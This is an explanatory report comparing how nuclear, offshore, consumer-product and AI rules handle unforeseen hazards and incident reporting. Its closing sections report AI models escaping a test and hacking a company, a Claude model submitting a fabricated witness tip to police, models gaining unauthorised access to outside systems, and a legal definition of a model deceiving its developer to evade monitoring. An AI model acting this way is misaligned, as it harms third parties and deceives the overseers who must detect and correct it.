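After Deepwater Horizon, the American government separated safety enforcement from leasing, as Britain had done after Piper Alpha. On 10 July 2026 the interior secretary signed an order recombining them, though royalty collection stays separate. The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* argues that companies' operational failures were the main cause of the Deepwater Horizon disaster, and states that the well-control and SEMS rules remain in force. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that people who investigated the old regulator have warned that the merger could weaken safety oversight. In August the department also proposed easing the special requirements for Arctic drilling, its second such attempt under President Trump, according to *Interior moves to ease Obama-era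 Arctic drilling requirements* (Anchondo, 2026).

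## What happens when a nuclear accident exceeds what the plant was designed for?

Nuclear regulators also start from a list, in their case a list of accidents, called design-basis accidents. Before a reactor can run, its owner must show that the plant would withstand each one. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) built this system in the 1960s, and its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), has run it since 1975. Owners at first had few specific legal duties for beyond-design-basis events.

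### How a design-basis accident works

The standard example is a clean break in the largest cooling pipe of a water-cooled reactor. Control rods stop the chain reaction, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, which will melt unless emergency pumps replace the lost water. The traditional American analysis has four steps:

1. *Postulate the event.* The pipe breaks right through and water pours out of both ends.
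2. *Make conservative assumptions.* The reactor was running 2% above its licensed power, and the fuel gives off 20% more decay heat than the standard estimate.
3. *Add a single failure.* The engineer assumes that the worst possible single fault also disables part of the safety equipment, for instance that one of two emergency generators does not start. The other must be able to do the job alone. This is the single-failure criterion.
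4. *Compare the result with fixed limits.* The metal cladding around the fuel must stay below 2,200°F (1,204°C), for example, and no more than 17% of its thickness may oxidise.

Engineers treat floods and earthquakes similarly. NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) explains that designers must consider the most severe natural events on record for the area and add a margin because the records are short and imprecise.

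The method grew out of the "maximum credible accident", the worst accident experts thought could really happen. Mounfield notes in *Safety Issues Siting Nuclear Power Plants* that the term's meaning varied with the type of reactor. In 1961 the AEC began to standardise the analysis, starting with the choice of sites. Its technical adviser Clifford Beck assumed that a major accident was unlikely and that engineers could estimate an upper limit on the radioactive material released, according to *The Commercial Demand is Born*, an online history of reactor licensing.

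Nobody had good evidence for which accidents were credible. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes a 1957 government study of a reactor that lost its coolant, emergency cooling and containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. It estimated up to 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. After polling experts, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) estimated that each reactor had about a one in a million chance of such an accident every year. It conceded that nobody knew the true figure or ever would.

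### Protection that does not depend on the list

Engineers therefore also rely on *defence in depth*, several independent layers of protection, so that safety never depends on just one. Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, trace the idea to armies that held several defensive lines instead of a single strong one. The paper also compares it to a ship with four fairly reliable engines, which is less likely to lose all power than a ship with one excellent engine. Using different types of engine makes a total loss of power even less likely.

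A nuclear plant's layers of protection include sound construction, backup cooling, a containment building and an evacuation plan. A containment building can hold in radioactive gas whether a pipe, a pump or an operator caused the fuel to melt. But the layers must be independent of one another, and in 1966 advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission discovered that two of them were not.

The advisers belonged to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), an independent expert panel. While reviewing large new reactors at Dresden in Illinois and Indian Point in New York, they realised that a molten core might melt through the reactor vessel and breach the containment. Some members wanted stronger containments. General Electric, a reactor manufacturer, proposed making emergency cooling so reliable that the core would never melt. Beck objected that this undervalued "independent lines of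 defense which differ in nature and in objective".

The AEC kept the containment requirement but mostly followed the industry's approach. A 1965 draft of its design criteria would have required the containment to survive even if emergency cooling failed completely. Wellock reports that the 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin" for such a failure. The containment, the last physical barrier, now depended partly on emergency cooling.

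### Small leaks and Three Mile Island

General Electric also argued in the 1960s that the AEC's list left out small mishaps that could grow into serious accidents. In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate how likely accidents of all sizes were. The *Reactor Safety Study*, which his team published in 1975, found that small leaks and routine upsets, combined with equipment faults and human error, were more likely to melt a core than the large pipe break that licensing focused on. Reviewers criticised the team's data and calculations, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew part of its support for the study.

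About two months later, on 28 March, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down normally. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested it had closed. Water escaped through the valve for more than two hours. A gauge misleadingly showed plenty of water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment held and little radiation escaped.

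The emergency pumps could have kept up with the leak if the operators had left them running as designed. Licensing analyses covered small breaks but concentrated on whether the equipment was powerful enough and gave little attention to how people might misread it. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the cooling. They recovered in time, but nobody passed the lesson on to Three Mile Island.

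After the accident, the NRC imposed about 120 actions per plant. *Enhancing Reactor Safety in the 21st Century* (Miller, Cubbage and colleagues, 2011) acknowledges that the agency adopted some of these without a structured review, later found that they added little safety, and withdrew them. One of the official inquiries recommended adding to the list of design-basis accidents and relying much more on quantitative risk analysis. The NRC encouraged owners to use this kind of analysis to search their plants for weaknesses but did not require it.

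### Searching for accidents with probabilities

In *probabilistic risk assessment*, which Rasmussen's team pioneered for reactors, analysts start with any event that could disrupt the plant, such as a leak or a power cut. They then trace what happens if each safety system works or fails. For each system, they draw a fault tree, which breaks the system's failure down into faults in valves, pumps and power supplies, and they estimate the probability of each fault. This produces a long list of accident sequences ranked by likelihood, including many with combinations of failures that the single-failure criterion does not cover.

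Suppose, for illustration, that a plant has a small leak once in 100 years and two emergency pumps, each of which fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, the leak leads to a melted core once in a million years:

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000 per year

If one pump failure in ten has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a shared manufacturing defect, the figure rises to about one in 93,000. Now suppose that operators wrongly turn the pumps off in one leak out of 100. That mistake alone melts the core once in 10,000 years:

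1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000 per year

An analyst who left the operators out of the calculation would understate the risk about tenfold. The result depends heavily on which accident sequences the analyst includes, because a sequence that nobody models adds nothing to the total and the plant looks safer than it is.

Estimates can also differ enormously for a failure that everyone has thought of. Around 1970, General Electric calculated that a reactor's automatic shutdown would fail less than once in 400 trillion attempts. Independent experts in three countries estimated between one failure in 100 attempts and one in 10,000, partly because they allowed for shared defects like one that had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. The AEC's informal target for any single accident scenario was one in 10 million a year, and Wellock points out that nobody could have confirmed such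 a figure without generations of operating experience.

### Adding one event at a time

A reactor's failure to shut down was outside the design basis, so regulators had to decide whether to write a separate rule for it. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the ACRS, warned that a country with 1,000 reactors might see such a failure every year. The argument was still going on in February 1983, when the automatic shutdown failed twice in four days at the Salem plant in New Jersey and operators had to stop the reactor by hand. A rule issued in 1984 required backup equipment that did not share the main system's weaknesses.

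The second addition was *station blackout*, the loss of all alternating-current power from the grid and the emergency generators. The *Reactor Safety Study* had identified it as a significant risk. A 1988 rule required each plant to show that it could cope with a blackout for a set time, typically four or eight hours, on the assumption that power would be back by then.

After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC ordered plant owners to prepare for losing large areas of a plant to fire or explosion, and to find ways to keep the fuel cool with whatever equipment was left. The order came much faster than the earlier rules, largely because the commissioners decided that the attacks had changed what counted as adequate protection.

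| Event | Early evidence | Requirement | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to shut down | Epler's warning, 1969 | Rule, 1984 | 15 years |
| Station blackout | *Reactor Safety Study*, 1975 | Rule, 1988 | 13 years |
| Loss of large areas | Attacks of September 2001 | Order, February 2002, and rule, 2009 | 5 months to the order |

None of these events went on the list of design-basis accidents. Equipment for a blackout, for example, did not have to meet the strict quality rules that apply to equipment for a pipe break. Miller and colleagues found that NRC inspectors also paid less attention to these additions, and very little to measures the industry had adopted voluntarily.

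### Fukushima

The magnitude 9.0 earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid. The three operating reactors shut down and the emergency generators started, as designed. The first large tsunami wave arrived about 40 minutes later.

When the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), obtained its first licence in the 1960s, the plant was designed to withstand a tsunami 3.1 metres high, based on a wave from Chile in 1960. By 2009 TEPCO had raised its estimate to about 6 metres. The 2011 wave was more than 14 metres high, about 8 metres above the plant's protection. The ground around the four oldest reactors was only 10 metres above sea level.

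The water flooded generators and switchgear and cut off all alternating-current power to five of the six reactors. Most of the backup power equipment was in low-lying rooms, so two generators per reactor gave little protection against a single flood. One air-cooled generator at Unit 6 kept working, and operators used it to save Units 5 and 6.

The operators of the other units worked in near darkness with few instruments. Unit 1 lost cooling within hours, Unit 3 after about 36 hours and Unit 2 after about 71. All three cores melted, and hydrogen explosions wrecked several buildings. Crews working on one reactor had to retreat from explosions and radiation at another. Analyzing each reactor separately would not reveal this problem.

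In 2002 a Japanese government panel concluded that a large tsunami-generating earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench off the coast. In 2008 TEPCO used that assessment to calculate a possible tsunami of up to 15.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi. Managers considered the assessment uncertain and asked a civil engineering society to study it instead of building defences straight away. TEPCO gave the figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

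A new seawall might not have saved the Fukushima Daiichi plant. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court rejected claims against the government, partly because the real tsunami was larger than predicted and came from a different direction. Watertight doors and a few generators on higher ground would have depended less on an accurate forecast. The Onagawa plant, closer to the earthquake, survived a wave of about 13 metres because its builders had put it on ground nearly 15 metres high.

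Japan's rules also excluded a long blackout. Under a 1990 official guide, designers did not need to consider one, because someone could be expected to repair the power lines or the generators. The wave was more severe than the designers had assumed, but officials knew about the hazard of a long blackout and chose to leave it out.

The NRC asked Miller and five colleagues to review American rules. They concluded that a similar accident was unlikely in the United States and that plants could safely keep running. But they described the rules as a "patchwork" of design-basis requirements, later additions and voluntary measures, and called the NRC's approach incomplete without "a strong program for dealing with the unexpected". They recommended a single category of "extended design-basis" requirements with its own quality standards.

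### Preparing for damage, whatever the cause

In March 2012, a year after the accident, the NRC ordered every American plant to prepare for an indefinite loss of alternating-current power. Plants respond in three phases. They first use installed equipment, such as batteries and pumps that run on the reactor's steam. Staff then connect portable pumps and generators kept on site, and finally bring in more equipment from elsewhere. The industry set up two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, to deliver it within 24 hours. If the batteries fail too, staff can run some pumps by hand and read instruments with portable meters.

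The order does not list the events that might cause the blackout. When the NRC turned it into a permanent rule, some commenters wanted it to name solar storms, cyberattacks on the grid, gas pipeline explosions and other threats. The agency declined because the range of possible events was "unbounded". Owners must instead assume a severe state of damage and show how they would keep the fuel cool. World Nuclear News' *NRC issues final rule on Fukushima lessons* (2019) describes that state as the loss of all normal and emergency power and of the site's ability to transfer heat safely to the environment.

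A portable pump can help after a flood, a storm or an attack that nobody predicted. The approach still relies on a list of sorts, because it assumes particular kinds of damage, and a pump will not help if the accident leaves nowhere to connect it. The portable equipment also has to survive the event. The 2019 rule requires "reasonable protection" only against natural events as large as those in the plant's original design basis, so a much larger flood could in principle destroy the pumps along with the generators they are meant to replace.

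### What the Commission took out of the rule

NRC staff had tried to close that gap. After Fukushima, plant owners had to recalculate their flood and earthquake hazards using modern methods, and the staff's draft rule of December 2016 would have required emergency plans to take the new figures into account. In January 2019, the commissioners voted three to two for a much shorter rule. Morgan Lewis' *Commissioners Disagree on Final Rulemaking in Response to Fukushima Accident* (2019) reports that the majority rejected large portions of the draft.

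| Requirement proposed in 2015 | Position after the 2019 rule |
|---|---|
| Emergency plans that work under the recalculated floods and earthquakes | NRC reviews each plant separately |
| Drills at least every eight years | Guidance |
| Set arrangements for staffing and communications | Guidance |
| Ability to estimate radiation from several reactors and fuel pools at once | Voluntary commitment by owners |

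The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation* argued that the Commission had ignored the main lesson of Fukushima. About two-thirds of American plants had found flooding or other hazards beyond their original design. At Palisades in Michigan, the recalculated flood level for intense local rain was more than 25 feet above the original design level.

The majority replied that the 2012 orders already gave adequate protection. *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2019), the official record of the decision, notes that most of the safety improvements were in place by the end of 2016 and that the NRC could still order changes at individual plants. The agency also argued that modern flood calculations include conservative assumptions, so a higher flood estimate does not by itself show that a plant is unsafe.

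Reviewing plants one at a time allows for these differences, but it also shifts the burden of proof. The final rule requires the NRC to justify each change it wants, whereas the staff's draft would have required every owner to prepare for the recalculated hazard.

### The backfit test

The majority based its decision on the *backfit rule*, which limits the new requirements the NRC can impose on plants that already have a licence. The NRC can act without weighing costs if a plant is breaking an existing requirement, if the change is necessary for adequate protection, or if the agency is redefining adequate protection. Otherwise, it must show that a change would substantially increase safety and that the benefit justifies the cost.

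Such a test is reasonable because owners need some assurance that regulators will not keep changing the design of a finished plant, and because some of the changes made after Three Mile Island turned out to be of little use. The American Nuclear Society reported that after Fukushima the NRC and the industry agreed that some modifications were needed but disagreed about how extensive they should be and how soon to make them. Because plants had already carried out the orders, the 2019 rule itself cost only about $110,000 per site.

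The test works poorly for accidents that are hard to imagine or measure. Suppose that better flood protection costs $5 million and cuts the chance of a severe accident by five in a million each year. If such an accident would cost $20 billion, the benefit over 30 years, without discounting, is $3 million:

0.000005 × $20 billion × 30 = $3 million

The protection fails the test. If the accident would cost $150 billion, the benefit is $22.5 million and the protection passes easily. Japan's government has estimated the cost of Fukushima at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion, so the larger figure is plausible. The probability matters just as much. If the risk assessment omits an accident, the calculated benefit of protecting against it is zero.

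The commissioners can avoid this problem by redefining adequate protection, as they did after 2001. Miller and colleagues urged them to do so again after Fukushima, and the 2012 order on blackouts was based on adequate protection. By 2019, a majority of commissioners saw no new information that justified going further.

### Design extension conditions

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes safety standards for governments, extended plant design to cover some beyond-design-basis events. Its 2012 standard requires designers to consider *design extension conditions*, which are accidents that are more severe than design-basis accidents or involve more failures, including some in which the core melts. Designers can use realistic instead of conservative assumptions, but must still keep releases of radiation within acceptable limits. The term was already in an IAEA draft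 of January 2010, and Finland and France had similar categories.

After Fukushima, France went further and ordered its existing plants to have a "hardened core" of essential equipment, including extra generators, that can withstand earthquakes and floods beyond the original design basis. This addresses the weakness in the American rule about protecting portable pumps, but costs much more.

In 2013 NRC staff proposed a similar "design-basis extension" category, and at least one commissioner saw merit in it, but the Commission did not adopt it. Someone still has to postulate design extension conditions, so they lengthen the list without making it complete. Their main advantage is that designers deal with severe accidents while they can still change the plant cheaply.

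### Licensing reform in 2026

The American list suits large water-cooled reactors, but several companies now want to build reactors cooled by gas, liquid metal or molten salt. Some of these have no high-pressure water pipe to break, but they may have hazards that water-cooled plants lack, such as sodium that burns in air. In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write a framework for any type of reactor by the end of 2027. The agency finished more than a year early, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026).

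Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes it as less prescriptive than the two older routes to a licence, which remain available. NRC says the rule gives developers more flexibility in design and operation, based on risk analyses. An applicant can concentrate on the accidents that matter for its own design. But defence in depth matters most for new kinds of reactor, because their risk analyses are likely to be the least reliable. There is little operating experience to supply failure rates or reveal accident sequences that the analysis missed.

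In May 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14300, which called for a much broader change, a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations, and set tight deadlines for licensing decisions (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal published that summer. In September the agency proposed further changes to licensing and oversight, which Newsroom America summarised as cutting outdated requirements and adding flexibility based on risk. The rule on portable equipment was still in force in July, according to the eCFR's *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events*.

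The first major reactor rule completed under the order came in October. It lets companies support a commercial application with test data from reactors that the Energy Department or the War Department has authorised. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. This matters because a demonstration reactor at a remote, dry site would provide little evidence about flooding at a coastal one.

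In November the NRC announced that it would narrow the work of the ACRS to safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman in support of the change. The narrower role could give the experts more time for unfamiliar designs, where they are probably most useful. However, the committee was reviewing larger versions of familiar reactors when it discovered that a molten core could breach the containment, and its consultant Epler found a weakness in shutdown systems that plants already used. The committee's ability to keep making such discoveries will depend on how readily the NRC lets it examine designs that do not look novel at first.

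## What must makers report when a product proves dangerous after sale?

Nuclear regulators do most of their checking before a reactor runs, but most consumer products go on sale without official approval, so the law relies on companies to report problems that emerge after sale. A duty to report can cover a hazard that nobody foresaw when writing a hazard list or reviewing the design, because evidence about the product triggers the duty, whatever the hazard is.

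Everyday use reveals faults that tests miss. Suppose one heater in 10,000 has a dangerous flaw. A company that tests 100 heaters has about a 1% chance of finding a flawed one (1 − 0.9999^100). If it then sells a million, about 100 customers will own a flawed heater, and some of them will complain. A handbook from the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), excerpted in Justia's *Injury and Accident Law*, says firms often learn of safety problems long before the Commission does. A duty to report may come too late for the first people hurt, but it can prevent further injuries.

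### The American duty for consumer products

Under section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, makers, importers, distributors and retailers must report a product if they obtain information that reasonably supports any of these conclusions:

1. it breaks a safety rule, standard or ban that the Commission enforces;
2. it has a defect that could create a substantial hazard;
3. it creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

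The first trigger depends on existing rules, while the other two can apply to any hazard. In Compliance's *CPSC Gets Aggressive about Failure to Report* calls the second trigger the most important basis for reporting. A defect can lie in the design, materials, packaging or instructions, so a product can be defective even if the factory made it exactly as planned. The Commission's rules give the example of a kite made of electrically conductive material, which could electrocute someone if it caught on a power line. A knife's sharpness is not a defect, because the knife would be useless without it.

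Whether a hazard is "substantial" depends on the pattern of the defect, the number of products sold and the severity of the possible injury, and a hazard can qualify even if nobody has been hurt.

A company must report within 24 hours of obtaining reportable information. If it is unsure whether information is reportable, it may investigate first, normally for no more than 10 working days. After that, CPSC presumes that the company knows everything a diligent investigation would have revealed. LegalFix's *§ 1115.14* reproduces a rule that normally allows at most five working days for a warning to reach the person responsible for reporting after an employee receives it.

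These presumptions make it harder for makers to benefit from ignorance. Under OSHA's workplace duty, however, an employer can benefit from ignorance, because its own safety records may help prove that it recognised a hazard.

### One complaint, step by step

Suppose a company has sold 40,000 electric kettles. On Monday 2 March a customer emails to say that the handle came loose while she was pouring. Water splashed the worktop, but she was unhurt.

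1. *The email reaches the right person.* The customer service team has until about Monday 9 March to pass it to the compliance manager.
2. *The manager checks the rules.* No safety rule covers kettle handles, so the first trigger does not apply.
3. *The company investigates.* One loose handle could mean a defect, but the customer might have dropped the kettle. The manager has until about Monday 23 March to find out.
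4. *Engineers find a cause.* On 16 March they discover two similar complaints and a batch of 6,000 kettles with screws that are too short.
5. *The company reports.* A defect that could pour boiling water over someone is very probably a substantial hazard, even with no injuries so far. The deadline is now 17 March, and the company cannot use up the rest of its 10 days.

The first report can be brief. Under the rules in CPSC (2005), the company can report by any means, but should confirm an unwritten report in writing within 48 hours. The report should describe the product, the possible defect and the risk of injury as far as the company knows them.

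If the engineers had found no similar complaints and clear signs that the customer had removed the handle herself, the company could reasonably have decided not to report. The decision would have been harder if they had found no clear evidence either way. CPSC staff advise companies to report when in doubt, and a company that does not report may later have to explain why.

### Three other reporting duties

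The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, requires manufacturers to report in two situations. A manufacturer with reason to believe that its product is dangerous must immediately correct the problem and inform the authorities, even if the product has caused only near misses. It must also report any accident in which the product killed someone or seriously harmed their health, whether or not it thinks the product is safe.

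The Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act of 2000 followed a scandal over Firestone tyres, many of them on Ford Explorers, which American officials linked to 271 deaths. Carmakers already had to report a safety defect within five working days of determining that one existed. The Act added early-warning reports, mostly quarterly, on deaths, injuries, complaints, warranty claims and other signs of trouble. Carmakers must send these reports even if they suspect no defect, so the regulator can look for patterns itself.

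This system also contains a list, since carmakers count complaints and warranty claims under about 20 named systems and components, such as brakes and airbags. Reports of deaths and injuries have a code for anything else, but the complaint counts do not, so a fault in an unusual component may not appear in the data until someone has been hurt.

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. EPA's guidance generally allows 30 days. An animal study can trigger the duty before anyone falls ill, which matters for diseases that take decades to develop and rarely lead customers to complain.

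| Duty | Trigger | Must someone have been hurt? | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US consumer products, section 15(b) | Rule breach, possible substantial hazard or unreasonable risk | No | 24 hours, after up to 10 working days to investigate |
| EU consumer products | Dangerous product, or an accident | Only for accident reports | Immediately, or without undue delay |
| US vehicles, early warning | Routine data on specified topics | No | Mostly quarterly |
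| US chemicals, section 8(e) | Evidence of substantial risk | No | Generally 30 days |

### Three companies that reported late

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small General Motors (GM) cars could slip out of position while the car was moving, which stalled the engine and disabled the airbags. GM's engineers knew by 2002 that the switch turned too easily, and drivers were complaining of stalls by 2005, but the company treated stalling as a matter of customer convenience. GM later admitted that it had known from about spring 2012 that the switch could disable the airbags, but it did not report the defect until February 2014.

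The case shows a weakness in a duty that starts when a company "determines" that a defect exists, because a company can postpone the determination. It also shows that data alone may not be enough. In 2007 an official at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration proposed investigating airbag failures in these cars, partly because of complaints and early-warning data, but the agency decided against it. Its staff did not understand that the switch's position could disable the airbags, although a Wisconsin state trooper had made that connection in a crash report the same year.

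DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. In 1981 the company found that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus. By 1991 it knew that the chemical had reached a public water supply at levels above DuPont's own safety guideline. EPA learned of the 1981 finding in 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer for a local farmer. Scientists later found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer.

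EPA had no enforceable limit for PFOA in drinking water until 2024, so for most of this period only a general reporting duty could have required DuPont to give officials the evidence. DuPont disputed that the law had required it to report, and it settled without admitting liability. The term "substantial risk" is vague enough to allow such disputes, but a narrower definition might have excluded an unfamiliar chemical.

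The Chinese manufacturer Gree made dehumidifiers that could overheat and catch fire. Its companies knew of the problem by September 2012 and kept selling them for at least six months before they told the CPSC. The recall followed in September 2013. In 2021 Gree became the first company to face criminal enforcement under the Consumer Product Safety Act, 49 years after Congress passed it. A jury convicted two executives of its American distributor in 2023, and in June 2025 a judge sentenced them to more than three years in prison each.

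| | GM | DuPont | Gree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company knew | Weak switch by 2002; danger to airbags by spring 2012 | 1981 | September 2012 |
| Regulator told | February 2014 | 2001, by an opposing lawyer | About spring 2013 |
| Delay | About 20 months on GM's own admission, or up to 12 years | About 20 years | At least 6 months |
| Harm | 124 deaths, according to GM's compensation fund | Contaminated water and six conditions with probable links to PFOA | More than 450 fires and $19 million in property damage |
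| Penalty | $35 million civil penalty and $900 million to settle criminal charges | $10.25 million, plus $6.25 million for environmental projects | $15.45 million civil penalty in 2016 and $91 million in the criminal case |

The harm figures include people hurt before the company had to report, so they do not measure how many injuries a prompt report would have prevented. The three cases are also notorious failures. A company that reports a loose kettle handle and recalls the batch leaves no comparable record, so judging the duties by these cases alone would be wrong.

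### Why companies report too little or too much

Under-reporting extends beyond a few notorious companies. In 1991, EPA offered reduced, capped penalties to companies that searched their files for studies they should have submitted under section 8(e), and companies handed in more than 10,000 studies.

A company that reports may face a recall, lawsuits and lost sales. Suppose that a recall would cost $40 million and that regulators have a 50% chance of discovering a failure to report. The maximum civil penalty under the Consumer Product Safety Act for a related series of violations is $17.15 million, so the expected penalty for silence is about $8.6 million:

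0.5 × $17.15 million ≈ $8.6 million

This leaves out injury claims and damage to the company's reputation, which may cost far more. But a company that weighed only civil penalties would stay silent. The prison sentences in the Gree case probably gave executives a stronger reason to report than another fine would have.

The CPSC also tries to make reporting less damaging for companies. A company that reports promptly and is ready to start a recall within 20 working days can use the Fast Track programme to avoid a preliminary finding that its product is a substantial hazard. The Commission normally keeps reports confidential, which encourages companies to be frank but can leave customers using a dangerous product while officials and the company negotiate.

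If penalties and official advice both favour reporting, cautious companies may report trivial faults too. CPSC says that many reports need no corrective action because staff conclude that the defect does not create a substantial hazard. Some unnecessary reports are inevitable if companies are to report before they are certain. However, each one takes staff time away from serious reports, and an understaffed regulator may miss a pattern in the reports it already has.

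### The Commission's position in 2026

The CPSC has lost staff and independence. Arnold & Porter's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls And Recent Enforcement Actions* (2026) reports that President Trump removed its three Democratic commissioners in May 2025. One of the two remaining members resigned that August, leaving Peter Feldman as the only commissioner. Before the resignation, the two had voted to delegate almost all of the Commission's authority to the chairman, and as of May 2026 no court had ruled on whether this was legal.

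The Commission had about 545 employees in the 2024 fiscal year and requested funding for 459 in 2026. The administration also wants to move the Commission's work into the Department of Health and Human Services, which would require an act of Congress. Consumer Federation of America (2026) and more than 130 other organisations and individuals asked congressional leaders to keep the agency independent.

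The CPSC announced on 8 September that two new commissioners had restored its quorum, in *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). The dismissed commissioners lost their legal challenge on appeal the same month, and a judge closed the case on 30 November, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026).

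People disagree about how well the agency now works. In October it published a favourable account of its inspector general's latest report, which recognised progress on longstanding management problems. But in Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* (2026), former staff said they feared the agency was weaker than ever. Companies still have the same legal duty to report, but they have less reason to comply if they doubt that anyone will act on a report or pursue a late one.

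### What counts as an AI incident?

Governments have also begun to require AI developers to report incidents. The definition of an incident largely determines whether these duties can cover unforeseen hazards.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report a "serious incident", which is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
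- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Providers generally have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, but 10 if it caused a death and two if it seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code for those providers also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, with a five-day deadline for reporting them.

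California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. An imminent danger of death or serious injury shortens the deadline to 24 hours. The law defines four kinds of incident:

1. someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results;
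2. a catastrophic risk causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" has its own closed definition, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving specified kinds of behaviour.

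New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and allows only 72 hours to report an incident. As amended, its definition of a reportable incident closely follows California's. The version the legislature first passed would also have covered some escapes and control failures that hurt nobody, if they gave evidence of a higher risk of critical harm.

All three definitions are closed lists, but most entries describe outcomes, so they can cover a death whose cause no drafter imagined. They handle near misses badly, though a near miss may be the best warning of a new hazard. Section 15(b) covers a defect that *could* create a substantial hazard, while three of California's four entries require actual harm.

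That gap mattered within months, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test in 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

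### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's AI models, was doing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages as part of a test. One page, run by the Philadelphia police, described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model submitted a made-up account of seeing "someone matching the description" nearby, although the page didn't describe a suspect.

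Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation of the instructions it gave the model. Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, open or log in to accounts, give personal data, or make "destructive" submissions. It had not forbidden submitting forms in general. The instructions were themselves a short list of forbidden actions followed by one vague term, and neither the list nor the term prevented the false witness statement.

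The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic found it in its logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police first learned of it from the company on 7 October, nine days later. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

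Anthropic published an account two days later in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which also described other cases and said that the cases identified so far had minimal real-world impact. None of the three AI laws would clearly have required anyone to report the Philadelphia tip.

| Rule | Would it cover the tip? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, if the police site had been European | Probably not | No serious harm, and no clear breach of fundamental rights obligations |
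| California's SB 53 | No | No death, injury or catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act, if it had been in force | No | Its list is close to California's |

The California law may also not apply, because it defines a frontier model by the amount of computing used to train it, and a small model such as Haiku may fall below the threshold. The fourth entry does not cover this case either, because the model deceived the police, not its developer.

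The result might be different if detectives had acted on the tip and arrested an innocent person, because European officials could then argue that the incident had breached fundamental rights. A wrongful arrest without bodily injury would still not be on California's list.

There is a case for reporting even a harmless tip to the state, because this one showed that a model would invent evidence in a murder case and that the company's monitoring could miss this for ten weeks. A regulator that received a few such reports from different companies might notice a pattern before someone was hurt.

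### Starting the clock

A broader definition would not have solved the problem of detection. If California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline had applied and run from 28 September, Anthropic would have had until 13 October in California and 1 October in New York. Telling the police on 7 October would have met only the California deadline. Neither period would have included the 72 days before anyone found the tip.

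Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. The fourth happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August, among transcripts that the first search had missed.

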